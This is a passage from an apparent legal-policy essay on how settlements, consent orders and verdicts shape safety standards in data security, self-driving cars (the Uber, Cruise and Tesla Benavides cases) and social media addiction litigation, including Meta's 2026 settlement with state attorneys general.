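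A company that signs a consent order gives up its right to appeal, so it usually cannot challenge the terms as LabMD did. The terms can still cause difficulty later, if the FTC accuses the company of violating them. The Eleventh Circuit imagined a hearing in which the FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable program needs some feature, the company's expert disagrees, and the order gives the judge no basis for choosing between them.

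If an AI developer agreed to keep "reasonable protections" for suicidal users, a judge could find it very hard to punish a violation. Enforcement would be easier if the developer had agreed to display a crisis line whenever its software detected a suicidal user, and to measure every month how often this failed. But such specific terms become outdated faster, and a competitor with a different product may learn less from them. A judge enforcing the design rules in Meta's consent judgment over social media would also need terms specific enough to apply.

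The *LabMD* decision binds only courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so many national companies could take their cases to the court that decided *LabMD*. The FTC responded by making its orders more specific. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that new orders required particular safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls, systems for patching software, and encryption.

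### Private suits and the injury requirement

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so victims of a data breach usually sue for negligence, breach of contract or violations of state law. In federal court they first have to show standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. If hackers have stolen someone's data but not yet misused it, that person may have trouble showing such an injury.

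Appeals courts disagreed about when people could sue over a breach. In 2011 the Third Circuit rejected a suit over a breach at the payroll company Ceridian because nobody had misused the data, so any injury was speculative. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit allowed a suit against the retailer Neiman Marcus, where thieves had already used about 9,200 of the 350,000 exposed cards. The court reasoned that hackers steal such data to misuse it. The Supreme Court made damages claims harder in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about false terrorist alerts in credit files. It held that a risk of future harm was not enough by itself, so the 6,332 people whose files TransUnion had not sent to anyone could not recover damages.

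Plaintiffs with standing still have to prove harm that the law compensates. Daniel Solove wrote on the TeachPrivacy blog that most courts dismissed breach claims for lack of harm. These rulings came at the start of a case, before the judge had any reason to examine the company's security.

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014) studied more than 230 federal breach suits from 2000 to 2010. They found that defendants settled 30 percent more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when a judge had certified a class action, which allows a suit to go ahead on behalf of a whole group. The cases best able to survive a challenge over injury were therefore also more likely to end before a court ruled on security. The researchers found only two breach cases that went to trial, according to Financier Worldwide's *Settlement trends in data breach litigation*.

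Consolidation further reduces the number of possible rulings. A single breach can lead to dozens of lawsuits, but they usually end up in one coordinated proceeding, as Edgeworth Economics' *Value of Personal Information and Data Breach Class Action Settlements* points out. The company can then resolve nearly all of them with one agreement.

Pennsylvania's supreme court did rule on the basic duty in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen the records of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital system, and used some of them to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had not properly encrypted the data or set up adequate firewalls. The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought that a new duty would bring a flood of lawsuits and that the legislature should decide the matter.

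The supreme court reversed the ruling. It held that an employer that collects sensitive data and stores it on an internet-connected computer system must use reasonable care to protect that data. It also held that the economic loss rule did not block the employees' claim for financial losses, because the duty did not come from a contract.

As in *Larsen*, the Corvair case, the employees had lost early and could appeal at once on a question of law. They had sued in state court, where the federal standing requirement doesn't apply. The ruling did not decide whether UPMC had been careless, and no jury did either, because UPMC settled in 2021 for about $2.65 million.

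By contrast, Georgia's supreme court found in May 2019, in a suit over a state agency's accidental email, that there was no general duty to safeguard personal information.

### Equifax

Two months later Equifax, a credit bureau based in Georgia, announced one of the largest breach settlements to date. In 2017 hackers had taken data on about 147 million people through a flaw in widely used software. A patch had been available for about two months before the theft began, but Equifax had failed to install it on the system the hackers entered.

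The evidence of carelessness was strong, and in January 2019 a federal trial judge allowed the main negligence claims to proceed. Equifax then agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to resolve claims by consumers, the FTC, another federal regulator and most of the states. The FTC's order required Equifax to assess its risks every year, adopt a policy for installing patches and have its board certify compliance annually. In the class settlement, Equifax also promised to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years.

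Some class members objected to the settlement and appealed. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit upheld nearly all of it. The court ruled on whether the plaintiffs had standing and whether the deal was fair, but not on how quickly a careful company has to patch its software.

### Whether security improved

It is hard to tell whether the settlements made data safer. The number of reported breaches is a poor measure because it also depends on disclosure laws and how active hackers are. A 2011 study by Romanosky, Acquisti and Rahul Telang estimated that state laws requiring companies to disclose breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent, but that is evidence about the effect of publicity, not of consent orders.

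Signing an order does not guarantee better security, although violating one can be expensive. Some companies allegedly kept neglecting security after they signed. LifeLock, which sells identity theft protection, agreed to an order in 2010 that required a security program. In 2015 it paid $100 million to settle FTC charges that it had violated the order, partly by failing to maintain that program.

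Private suits may have encouraged a different precaution, which was to offer customers free credit monitoring after a breach. Romanosky and colleagues found that the odds of a lawsuit were about six times lower when a company did this. The offer may not have caused the whole difference, but it would have been a cheap way to reduce legal risk without making the next breach less likely.

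## Driver assistance and robotaxis: Uber, Cruise and Tesla

The injury from a car crash is usually obvious, whereas people who sue over a data breach often struggle to prove one. Suits over automated driving can therefore move on to what the company should have done. They also involve some of the first deaths linked to machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following only hand-written rules.

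In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla Model S drove into a truck that was crossing the highway. He was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from other cars but relies on the driver to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order changes, recommended in 2017 that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. Eight years later, the recommendation became important evidence against Tesla.

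### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber settled with her husband and daughter on undisclosed terms less than two weeks later, before they had filed a lawsuit.

The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car was driving itself. Volvo later simulated the crash 20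 times with that braking on, and the car avoided her in 17.

This would have been strong evidence in a negligence suit, but the family had settled 20 months earlier. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, so no court examined Uber's design in the criminal case either. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's tests within days of the crash. When the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and left Volvo's braking system on.

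Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a similar case in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise settled with her, and press reports in May 2024 put the payment at between $8 million and $12 million.

Regulators acted much faster than a court could have. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.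 Both penalties were for omissions in Cruise's reports, not for how the car drove. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla's early wins and the Huang settlement

Tesla was more willing to go to trial, at least at first. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a driver whose Model S had swerved into a curb. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*, jurors said afterwards that they blamed driver distraction, since Tesla had warned drivers about the system. That autumn Tesla also won the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot, in Riverside, California. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had been drinking.

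Two more Autopilot cases were then due for trial in March 2024, according to Fortune (2023). One concerned Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Model X steered off a California freeway and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour. The NTSB had found that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and that Huang was probably playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled with his family for an undisclosed amount, and the filing came one day before the rescheduled trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). The other case was *Benavides v. Tesla*.

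### The claims in *Benavides*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

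Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon made four claims against Tesla: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the Southern District of Florida issued the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), deciding which of them a jury would hear.

She threw out two of the claims. The manufacturing claim failed because nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects and asked her to wait until experts had worked out how to classify such mistakes, but she refused. The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

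The design claim had stronger support. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them turn it on anywhere. The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla should have blocked it on unsuitable roads (geofencing), and pointed out that Cadillac's rival system already did this. They also criticized how the car monitored its driver. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using it. One expert thought that Tesla should have disabled the steering feature for a week after three lockouts.

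Tesla answered that its design met the industry standards of 2019, under which the driver alone decides when to use the system. It also argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. McGee admitted he would have seen the intersection if he had looked up, but he also testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision. Bloom held that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and a jury could find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent.

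On the warning claim, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash, which was less obvious given its name and the company's publicity. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention that they might die if they didn't, so she treated them as instructions, not warnings. The manual did mention death, but McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat the claim. However, the manual was available only on the touchscreen, and a jury could decide that Tesla had made it too hard to find.

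In discussing obvious dangers, Bloom cited the order that another Florida federal judge had issued five weeks earlier in the Character.AI case. Persuasive rulings can therefore influence other AI cases quickly, even if the suits that produced them later settle.

### The verdict

At the trial in Miami in July 2025, the jurors had to decide whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, whether Tesla's warnings were adequate, and whether either failing was a substantial cause of the injuries. They then had to divide the fault and decide whether to award punitive damages.

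Much of the evidence was about missing data. The car had recorded what it detected before the crash and sent a copy to Tesla, but for years the plaintiffs could not get the full record from the company. A specialist they hired eventually recovered it from the car's computer. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data that its cars would otherwise keep. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the judge had already found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. The judge also ruled that the jury could not use the issue to justify punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its design was defective. One of the plaintiffs' experts told reporters that she thought a cover-up had driven the punitive award.

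On August 1 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla owed only its share of the $129 million, about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

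Florida allows punitive damages in car design cases only for conduct reckless enough to be comparable to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider them because Tesla had not geofenced Autopilot, even though the NTSB had recommended it and there was evidence that Tesla could have done it.

Other manufacturers still could not tell from the verdict which precautions to take. The plaintiffs had argued that the car needed geofencing, better driver monitoring, better automatic braking and clearer warnings. Tesla complained in its motion that nobody could tell which of these theories the jury had accepted. A manufacturer trying to avoid the same result would not know whether geofencing alone was enough.

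### The appeal and the questions still open

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the award or at least reduce the punitive part, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). They argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver assistance had failed in committee in March 2026.

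Tesla and the attorneys general say that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Applying that cap to Tesla's share would reduce the total it owes to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution bars punitive damages from exceeding compensatory damages, and that its share of the compensatory damages should be only $23 million. If it won on both points, it would owe at most $46 million.

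A Florida appeals court has already ruled on Autopilot. Jeremy Banner died in the state in 2019 when his Model 3 hit a tractor-trailer, and a trial judge allowed his family to seek punitive damages. Florida lets defendants appeal such orders immediately, and the appeals court reversed this one in February 2025. It held that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, so Tesla had not been reckless enough to justify punitive damages. Tesla settled the rest of the case that July, days before the *Benavides* trial began, as Sri reported in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*. Tesla therefore gained a favorable precedent on punitive damages without risking a verdict on the design. In *Benavides*, Bloom declined to follow the ruling because she had fuller evidence than the Banner court had seen.

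No appellate court has answered any of the five open questions about AI liability in these cases. Two of the questions hardly arise, because nobody disputes that a car is a product, and steering is not speech. A third, whether a company owes a duty to people who never used its system, did not block the claims against Tesla. Tesla did not dispute that it owed the two victims a duty to warn, and Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly let bystanders bring such claims. The crash-design rulings of the 1960s and 1970s had already made manufacturers responsible for foreseeable collisions.

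Tesla's challenge to the verdict raises the other two questions, about reasonable precautions and about causation when a person also acts carelessly. The *Banner* opinion comes close to answering the first, but it concerned punitive damages, and conduct can be careless or a design defective without being reckless enough to justify them. The Eleventh Circuit could decide either question in a binding opinion, or avoid both by ordering a new trial over the evidence about data, Elon Musk's statements or other crashes.

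The Ninth Circuit ruled for Tesla in October 2026 in a class action by buyers who said the company had misled them about self-driving features. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the court overturned the class certification. Tesla had argued that there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the statement at issue. The dispute was over whether buyers could sue as a group, not how safe the cars were.

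### Did Tesla try the weak claims and settle the strong ones?

| Date | Case or place | Who died or was hurt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Los Angeles | Driver | Tesla won at trial |
| October 2023 | Riverside | Driver and passengers | Tesla won at trial |
| April 2024 | Huang | Driver | Settled the day before trial |
| May 2024 | Speckman | Passenger | Settled shortly before trial |
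| April 2025 | Leach | Driver | Settled a year before trial |
| July 2025 | Banner | Driver | Settled |
| August 2025 | *Benavides* | Two bystanders | $243 million verdict |
| September 2025 | Maldonado | Teenager in another vehicle | Settled a month before trial |
| September 2025 | Gardena | People in another car | Settled |
| June 2026 | Full Self-Driving crash | Pedestrian | Settled |
| September 2026 | Mendoza | Driver and passenger | Settled within two months of trial |

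The two wins in 2023 fit the prediction that a repeat player fights weak claims and settles strong ones. In both, the jury could easily blame the driver. Mendoza, which Tesla settled, also fits. A Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles per hour, and data reportedly showed that the driver had kept contact with the steering wheel, according to Carscoops. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that a federal judge had already called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading."

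Other settlements fit less well. Clyde Leach's estate claimed that his Model Y had suddenly accelerated into a pillar at an Ohio gas station. Tesla blamed the driver, a defense of the kind that had worked in 2023, but settled a year before the trial date (Carrier Management, 2025). Tesla also settled the Speckman case, over a 2016 crash and fire, after failing to get it dismissed (The Star, 2024), but that failure does not show how strong the claim was.

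Tesla's heavy loss in *Benavides* does not by itself make the case an exception, because the prediction depends on what a company believes before trial, and Tesla had reasons to think this claim was weak. The driver had admitted fault and had his foot on the accelerator, two juries had sided with Tesla in earlier cases, and the *Banner* ruling had just favored Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. If Tesla had foreseen the $243 million award, and if trial costs and later claims are left out, refusing made sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25 percent (60/243).

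Tesla may have underestimated the importance of the victims being bystanders. When a driver sues, his own carelessness counts against him. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong and had never agreed to watch the road, so the jury could put most of the blame on McGee and still order Tesla to pay damages.

The table does not show a clear increase in settlements after *Benavides*, although Electrek reports that Tesla has settled "case after case" since. It lists four in the 16 months before the verdict and four in the 13 months after it, and it is probably incomplete. Electrek also describes *Benavides* as the one time Tesla did not settle, which overlooks the 2023 trials. The kind of case did change. The injured people in the four earlier settlements had all been inside the Tesla, while three of the four later ones involved people outside it, as in *Benavides*. The Maldonado and Gardena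 settlements came within seven weeks of the verdict, when trials in both cases were about a month away, according to Particle.news.

The verdict probably also raised the amounts paid to settle such claims, but the terms are confidential. It gave lawyers a figure to negotiate from, which fits Depoorter's account of settlements as benchmarks. It has not led to more trials of the same issue, and so far other courts have only Bloom's orders to learn from.

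### Standards from regulators

Regulators have been more specific than the courts. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. The agency investigated about two million Teslas, and in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* it counted 467 crashes and 14 deaths and concluded that Autopilot's controls might not keep drivers engaged enough to prevent crashes. Tesla recalled those cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers. Crashes continued, so in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether those changes were enough.

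The recall set a minimum for one company's cars and did not require geofencing, which the NTSB had recommended in 2017. But regulators' documents can still affect a lawsuit, much as the FTC's complaints could have guided companies on data security. In *Benavides*, the NTSB recommendation helped the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. Bloom also let the jury hear about crashes in an NHTSA report, though only as evidence that Tesla knew about them. Tesla argues that it followed industry standards NHTSA had endorsed, so NHTSA's work can support either side.

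Other manufacturers and plaintiffs would learn more from the crash reports if they could read them in full. Electrek found that Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9 percent of its reports, while General Motors, Ford and Toyota redact almost none. Investigators can sometimes supply the missing details. After a Model 3 drove into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had overridden part of the system in the same way, so a suit over the Texas death would raise the causation question that Tesla has put to the Eleventh Circuit.

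## Social media: test trials, verdicts and a settlement that sets design rules

Nobody in the Tesla cases disputed that a car is a product, or that Tesla had to consider people its cars might hit. Social media companies have contested both kinds of question. Thousands of young users and their families claim that Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat kept the users scrolling compulsively and caused depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The companies deny this and have argued that an app is not a product, that their feeds are protected speech and that Section 230 bars the claims.

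The social media suits are the closest recent comparison to those over AI chatbots. In both, the injured person is often a teenager, the harm is often psychological, and the plaintiff blames a design meant to hold attention. Section 230 is a weaker defense against the chatbot plaintiffs, though, because a chatbot company's software writes its own replies, while Meta's Instagram and Facebook mostly show what other people post.

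### Suing over design instead of content

A parent who sued over a harmful video another user posted would probably lose under Section 230. The families' lawyers instead challenged features that work the same way whatever a video contains, such as endless feeds, late-night notifications and weak age checks.

The Ninth Circuit had opened this route in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). A Snapchat filter let users display their speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at well over 100 miles per hour, and their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the appeals court reversed the dismissal because the claim treated Snap as the designer of a product, not as a publisher. Like Larsen in the Corvair case, the parents could appeal at once because they had lost.

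State attorneys general took a similar approach, suing Meta over its own product design, business practices and alleged misrepresentations. Courts in Massachusetts had already allowed such a claim to proceed (Fortune, 2026).

Most of the suits are in two coordinated proceedings. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California proceeding in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal one in Oakland. Each combines more than 3,000 cases, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). The federal proceeding has separate tracks, including one for school districts.

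In late 2023 both judges let part of the litigation go ahead. Kuhl rejected the product liability claims because she did not consider the platforms to be products, but allowed negligence claims. Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed product claims over weak age checks and parental controls, since a company could improve those without changing what it publishes. She ruled out claims over the lack of default time limits and overnight blocks, because such limits would mean publishing less of other people's content.

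Meta tried to get an appellate ruling before any federal trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that it did not yet have jurisdiction, because Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company that loses a Section 230 argument early therefore usually has to wait for a final judgment to appeal. If it settles first, the appeals court never rules on the issue.

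### The verdict in *K.G.M.*

Judges in a coordinated proceeding cannot try thousands of cases, so they choose a few as bellwether trials, often from candidates that the two sides propose. The results show lawyers how juries respond to the evidence and what the remaining cases may be worth.

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles test case was a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. In March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages.

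The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing and operating its platform, whether it should have warned users of the danger, and whether its failings were a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s injuries. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that they found against the companies on both design and warnings. Because of Section 230, Kuhl had told them not to hold the companies responsible for the content of posts and videos she saw. To award punitive damages, a California jury must also find clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

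In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta is appealing.

The appeal could produce the first binding answers to some of the open questions. California's appeals court could hold that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects features such as an endless feed, which would end many other cases. It could also decide that K.G.M. did not prove that the design, as opposed to the content or other troubles in her life, caused her illness. A published opinion on either point would bind California trial courts, including those hearing injury suits against OpenAI.

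The court is less likely to decide which precautions a careful company takes. If it upholds the verdict, it may say only that the evidence was enough for a reasonable jury, without identifying which feature made the design negligent. It is also unlikely to decide whether an app is a product, because K.G.M. won on negligence. Meta can still settle with her before the court rules. The award is tiny for Meta, so the company's main interest in the appeal is the effect on the other cases.

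### New Mexico's two orders

Meta lost a second case in the spring of 2026, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). New Mexico's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. A jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law, and the company had to pay $375 million.

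The state also asked a judge to make Meta pay to reduce the harm to young people, a remedy called abatement. In August the court ordered the company to pay for a $567 million fund, according to a headline accompanying *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). New Mexico's case differs from most of the others here because a court imposed the remedy after a contested trial. An appeal from either order could lead to a binding ruling in New Mexico on consumer protection and abatement, but not on the level of care that negligence law requires.

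### Test cases that disappeared

Settlements prevented most of the other trials planned for 2026. The first federal trial would have been over a suit by the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky, which wanted the companies to pay for what schools had spent on students' mental health. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Meta settled in May. The other three companies also settled.

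The plaintiff in the second Los Angeles trial, due in July, was a Florida teenager known as R.K.C. YouTube settled with him a month before the trial (Patton, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*, 2026), and TikTok and Snap also settled. That left Meta as the only defendant, and R.K.C. dropped his case against it days before the trial. His lawyers said he wanted to concentrate on his recovery and avoid a long trial (The Straits Times, *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case*, 2026).

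Kuhl then combined the cases of two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., for a trial in the fall. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks in advance, Meta at the end of October, and Snap on November 2, during jury selection.

| Case | Due for trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | February 2026 | TikTok and Snap settled; $6 million verdict against Meta and Google |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Early 2026 | $375 million after a jury verdict, then a $567 million abatement fund |
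| Breathitt County schools, Oakland | Mid-2026 | All four companies settled |
| R.K.C., Los Angeles | July 2026 | Three companies settled; plaintiff dropped the case against Meta |
| Four states v. Meta, Oakland | August 2026 | Settled in the second week of trial |
| Alabama v. TikTok | September 2026 | TikTok settled for at least $100 million |
| S.J. and K.D.B., Los Angeles | Fall 2026 | All four companies settled |

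Only two of these seven cases produced a verdict. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that bellwether trials are a kind of statistical sampling, which fails if the parties keep taking cases out of the sample. The one verdict in Los Angeles is weak evidence of how other juries would decide, because plaintiffs with only a 5 percent chance in each trial will still sometimes win the first. Five wins out of five would have been much stronger evidence, because even plaintiffs with a 55 percent chance in each trial would win all five only about one time in 20.

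The verdict is an equally poor guide to what the cases are worth. At $6 million each, the roughly 3,000 cases in Los Angeles would cost the companies $18 billion, but some plaintiffs would lose and others were less badly hurt. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what the later test plaintiffs received.

The settlements partly fit the pattern of a repeat player that fights weak claims and settles strong ones. The loss in *K.G.M.* may have convinced the companies that a typical claim is strong enough to settle. But Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks they are now settling even cases they might win. He thinks their causation defense is decent but hard to explain to a jury that dislikes them.

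R.K.C.'s case is harder to interpret. Meta was apparently ready to defend it, which would be consistent with a weak claim, but a teenager who has already settled with three companies also has less reason to go through a trial against a fourth.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in later cases too. Mark Lanier, who was to try the case of S.J. and K.D.B., said that teenagers needed real design changes and that lawyers would "keep trying these cases" until companies made them. But his clients settled, and a confidential payment does not oblige a company to change its design.

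### The terms of Meta's settlement with the states

State attorneys general can demand design changes. Nearly all of them investigated the industry together from 2021, and many sued Meta in October 2023. On August 18, 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began a test trial in Oakland that was expected to last through October. Meta settled on August 26.

The trial probably helped conclude settlement talks that were already under way. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). James Steyer, who runs the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to the evidence emerging in court and a bill pending in California. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, thought Meta wanted to spare its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from testifying.

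Press reports give different totals because they count different things. Bansal and Hendrix put the agreement with 52 attorneys general at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed and about $5 billion depends on Meta's rivals. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the exhibits to the agreement add up to a maximum of $17.2 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives a total of roughly $18 billion because it includes Texas's separate deal, which is worth more than $1 billion.

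Meta pays over ten years, so even the maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. Jain called the amount a rounding error. The design terms may matter more. Meta has to cut teenagers off after a daily limit, block them overnight, mute notifications during school hours and hide like counts by default. It must offer a chronological feed and ban some filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year it also has to sort users into under-13s, teenagers and adults, and its methods must meet set accuracy levels.

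Some terms become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments. Platformer describes the tighter limits:

| | At first | If the three rivals accept similar duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for teenagers | Two hours | One hour per app |
| Overnight block | Six hours | Nine hours |
| Total payments | $12 billion | Up to about $17.1 billion |

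The condition addresses a competition problem. If Instagram alone locks teenagers out at night, some will open TikTok instead. Meta would pay about $5 billion more if its rivals came under the same limits, but it would lose fewer users to them. That can happen through a settlement, a state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, doubted that the companies would volunteer. She pointed out to Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that a law in a single state might trigger the condition nationally, which gives the attorneys general a reason to press for legislation.

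Under other clauses, a state that gives a rival better terms on comparable claims has to give Meta the same treatment. If Meta accepts stricter terms in one state, all the states get them within 30 days. A new app can also undo the industry-wide condition if it works like the existing ones, has at least 5 million teenage users and keeps users for at least 30 minutes a day over four months in a row.

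An independent auditor, acceptable to both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general, will check compliance. The auditor can see Meta's internal data and documents and can report directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

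### Whether the terms are a standard of care

The settlement terms do not set a legal standard of care, although Meta (2026) called them a "new industry standard". Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided that a careful platform must lock teenagers out after two hours. The design terms bind only Meta, and according to Cooper they last five years. Families who did not sign the agreement normally cannot enforce it, and rivals can ignore it unless a law or their own settlement binds them.

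The terms are at least easier to enforce than the FTC's orders before *LabMD* to keep data "reasonably" secure, because a judge can tell whether an app closed after two hours. The vaguer provisions may be harder to enforce, since Cooper found that some rely on Meta's own definitions of harmful content.

A plaintiff in a later negligence suit could make some use of the settlement. Federal evidence rules generally bar using a settlement to prove that the settled claim was valid, or a company's later safety improvements to prove that it had been careless before. But a plaintiff can use improvements to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it, and most courts apply the limit only to the defendant's own improvements. Someone suing Snap could therefore point to a large competitor that blocks teenagers overnight. The owners of the coal barges in *The T. J. Hooper* had a similar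 argument, because one towing line already supplied its tugs with radios.

The limits would become industry custom if all four companies adopted them. A company that followed them could then use that custom in its defense, including against a plaintiff who argued that the feed itself was dangerous. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who fears something similar, called the settlement a Trojan horse that moves the country toward industry self-regulation, with no duty of care and new barriers for smaller competitors.

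### Who could have objected

In a joint motion, the parties asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve a consent judgment for the 29 states in the federal case. The other attorneys general joined the underlying settlement agreement. Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether the deal was "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy. Courts presume that a consent judgment is valid if experienced lawyers negotiated it at arm's length.

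The judge approved the settlement on the day the parties filed it. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, she first held a hearing and pressed the lawyers on the details. But both sides there wanted her approval. Teenagers, parents and rival companies did not get the notice and chance to object that people affected by a class settlement receive, and an outsider who wanted to intervene had only a few hours to ask.

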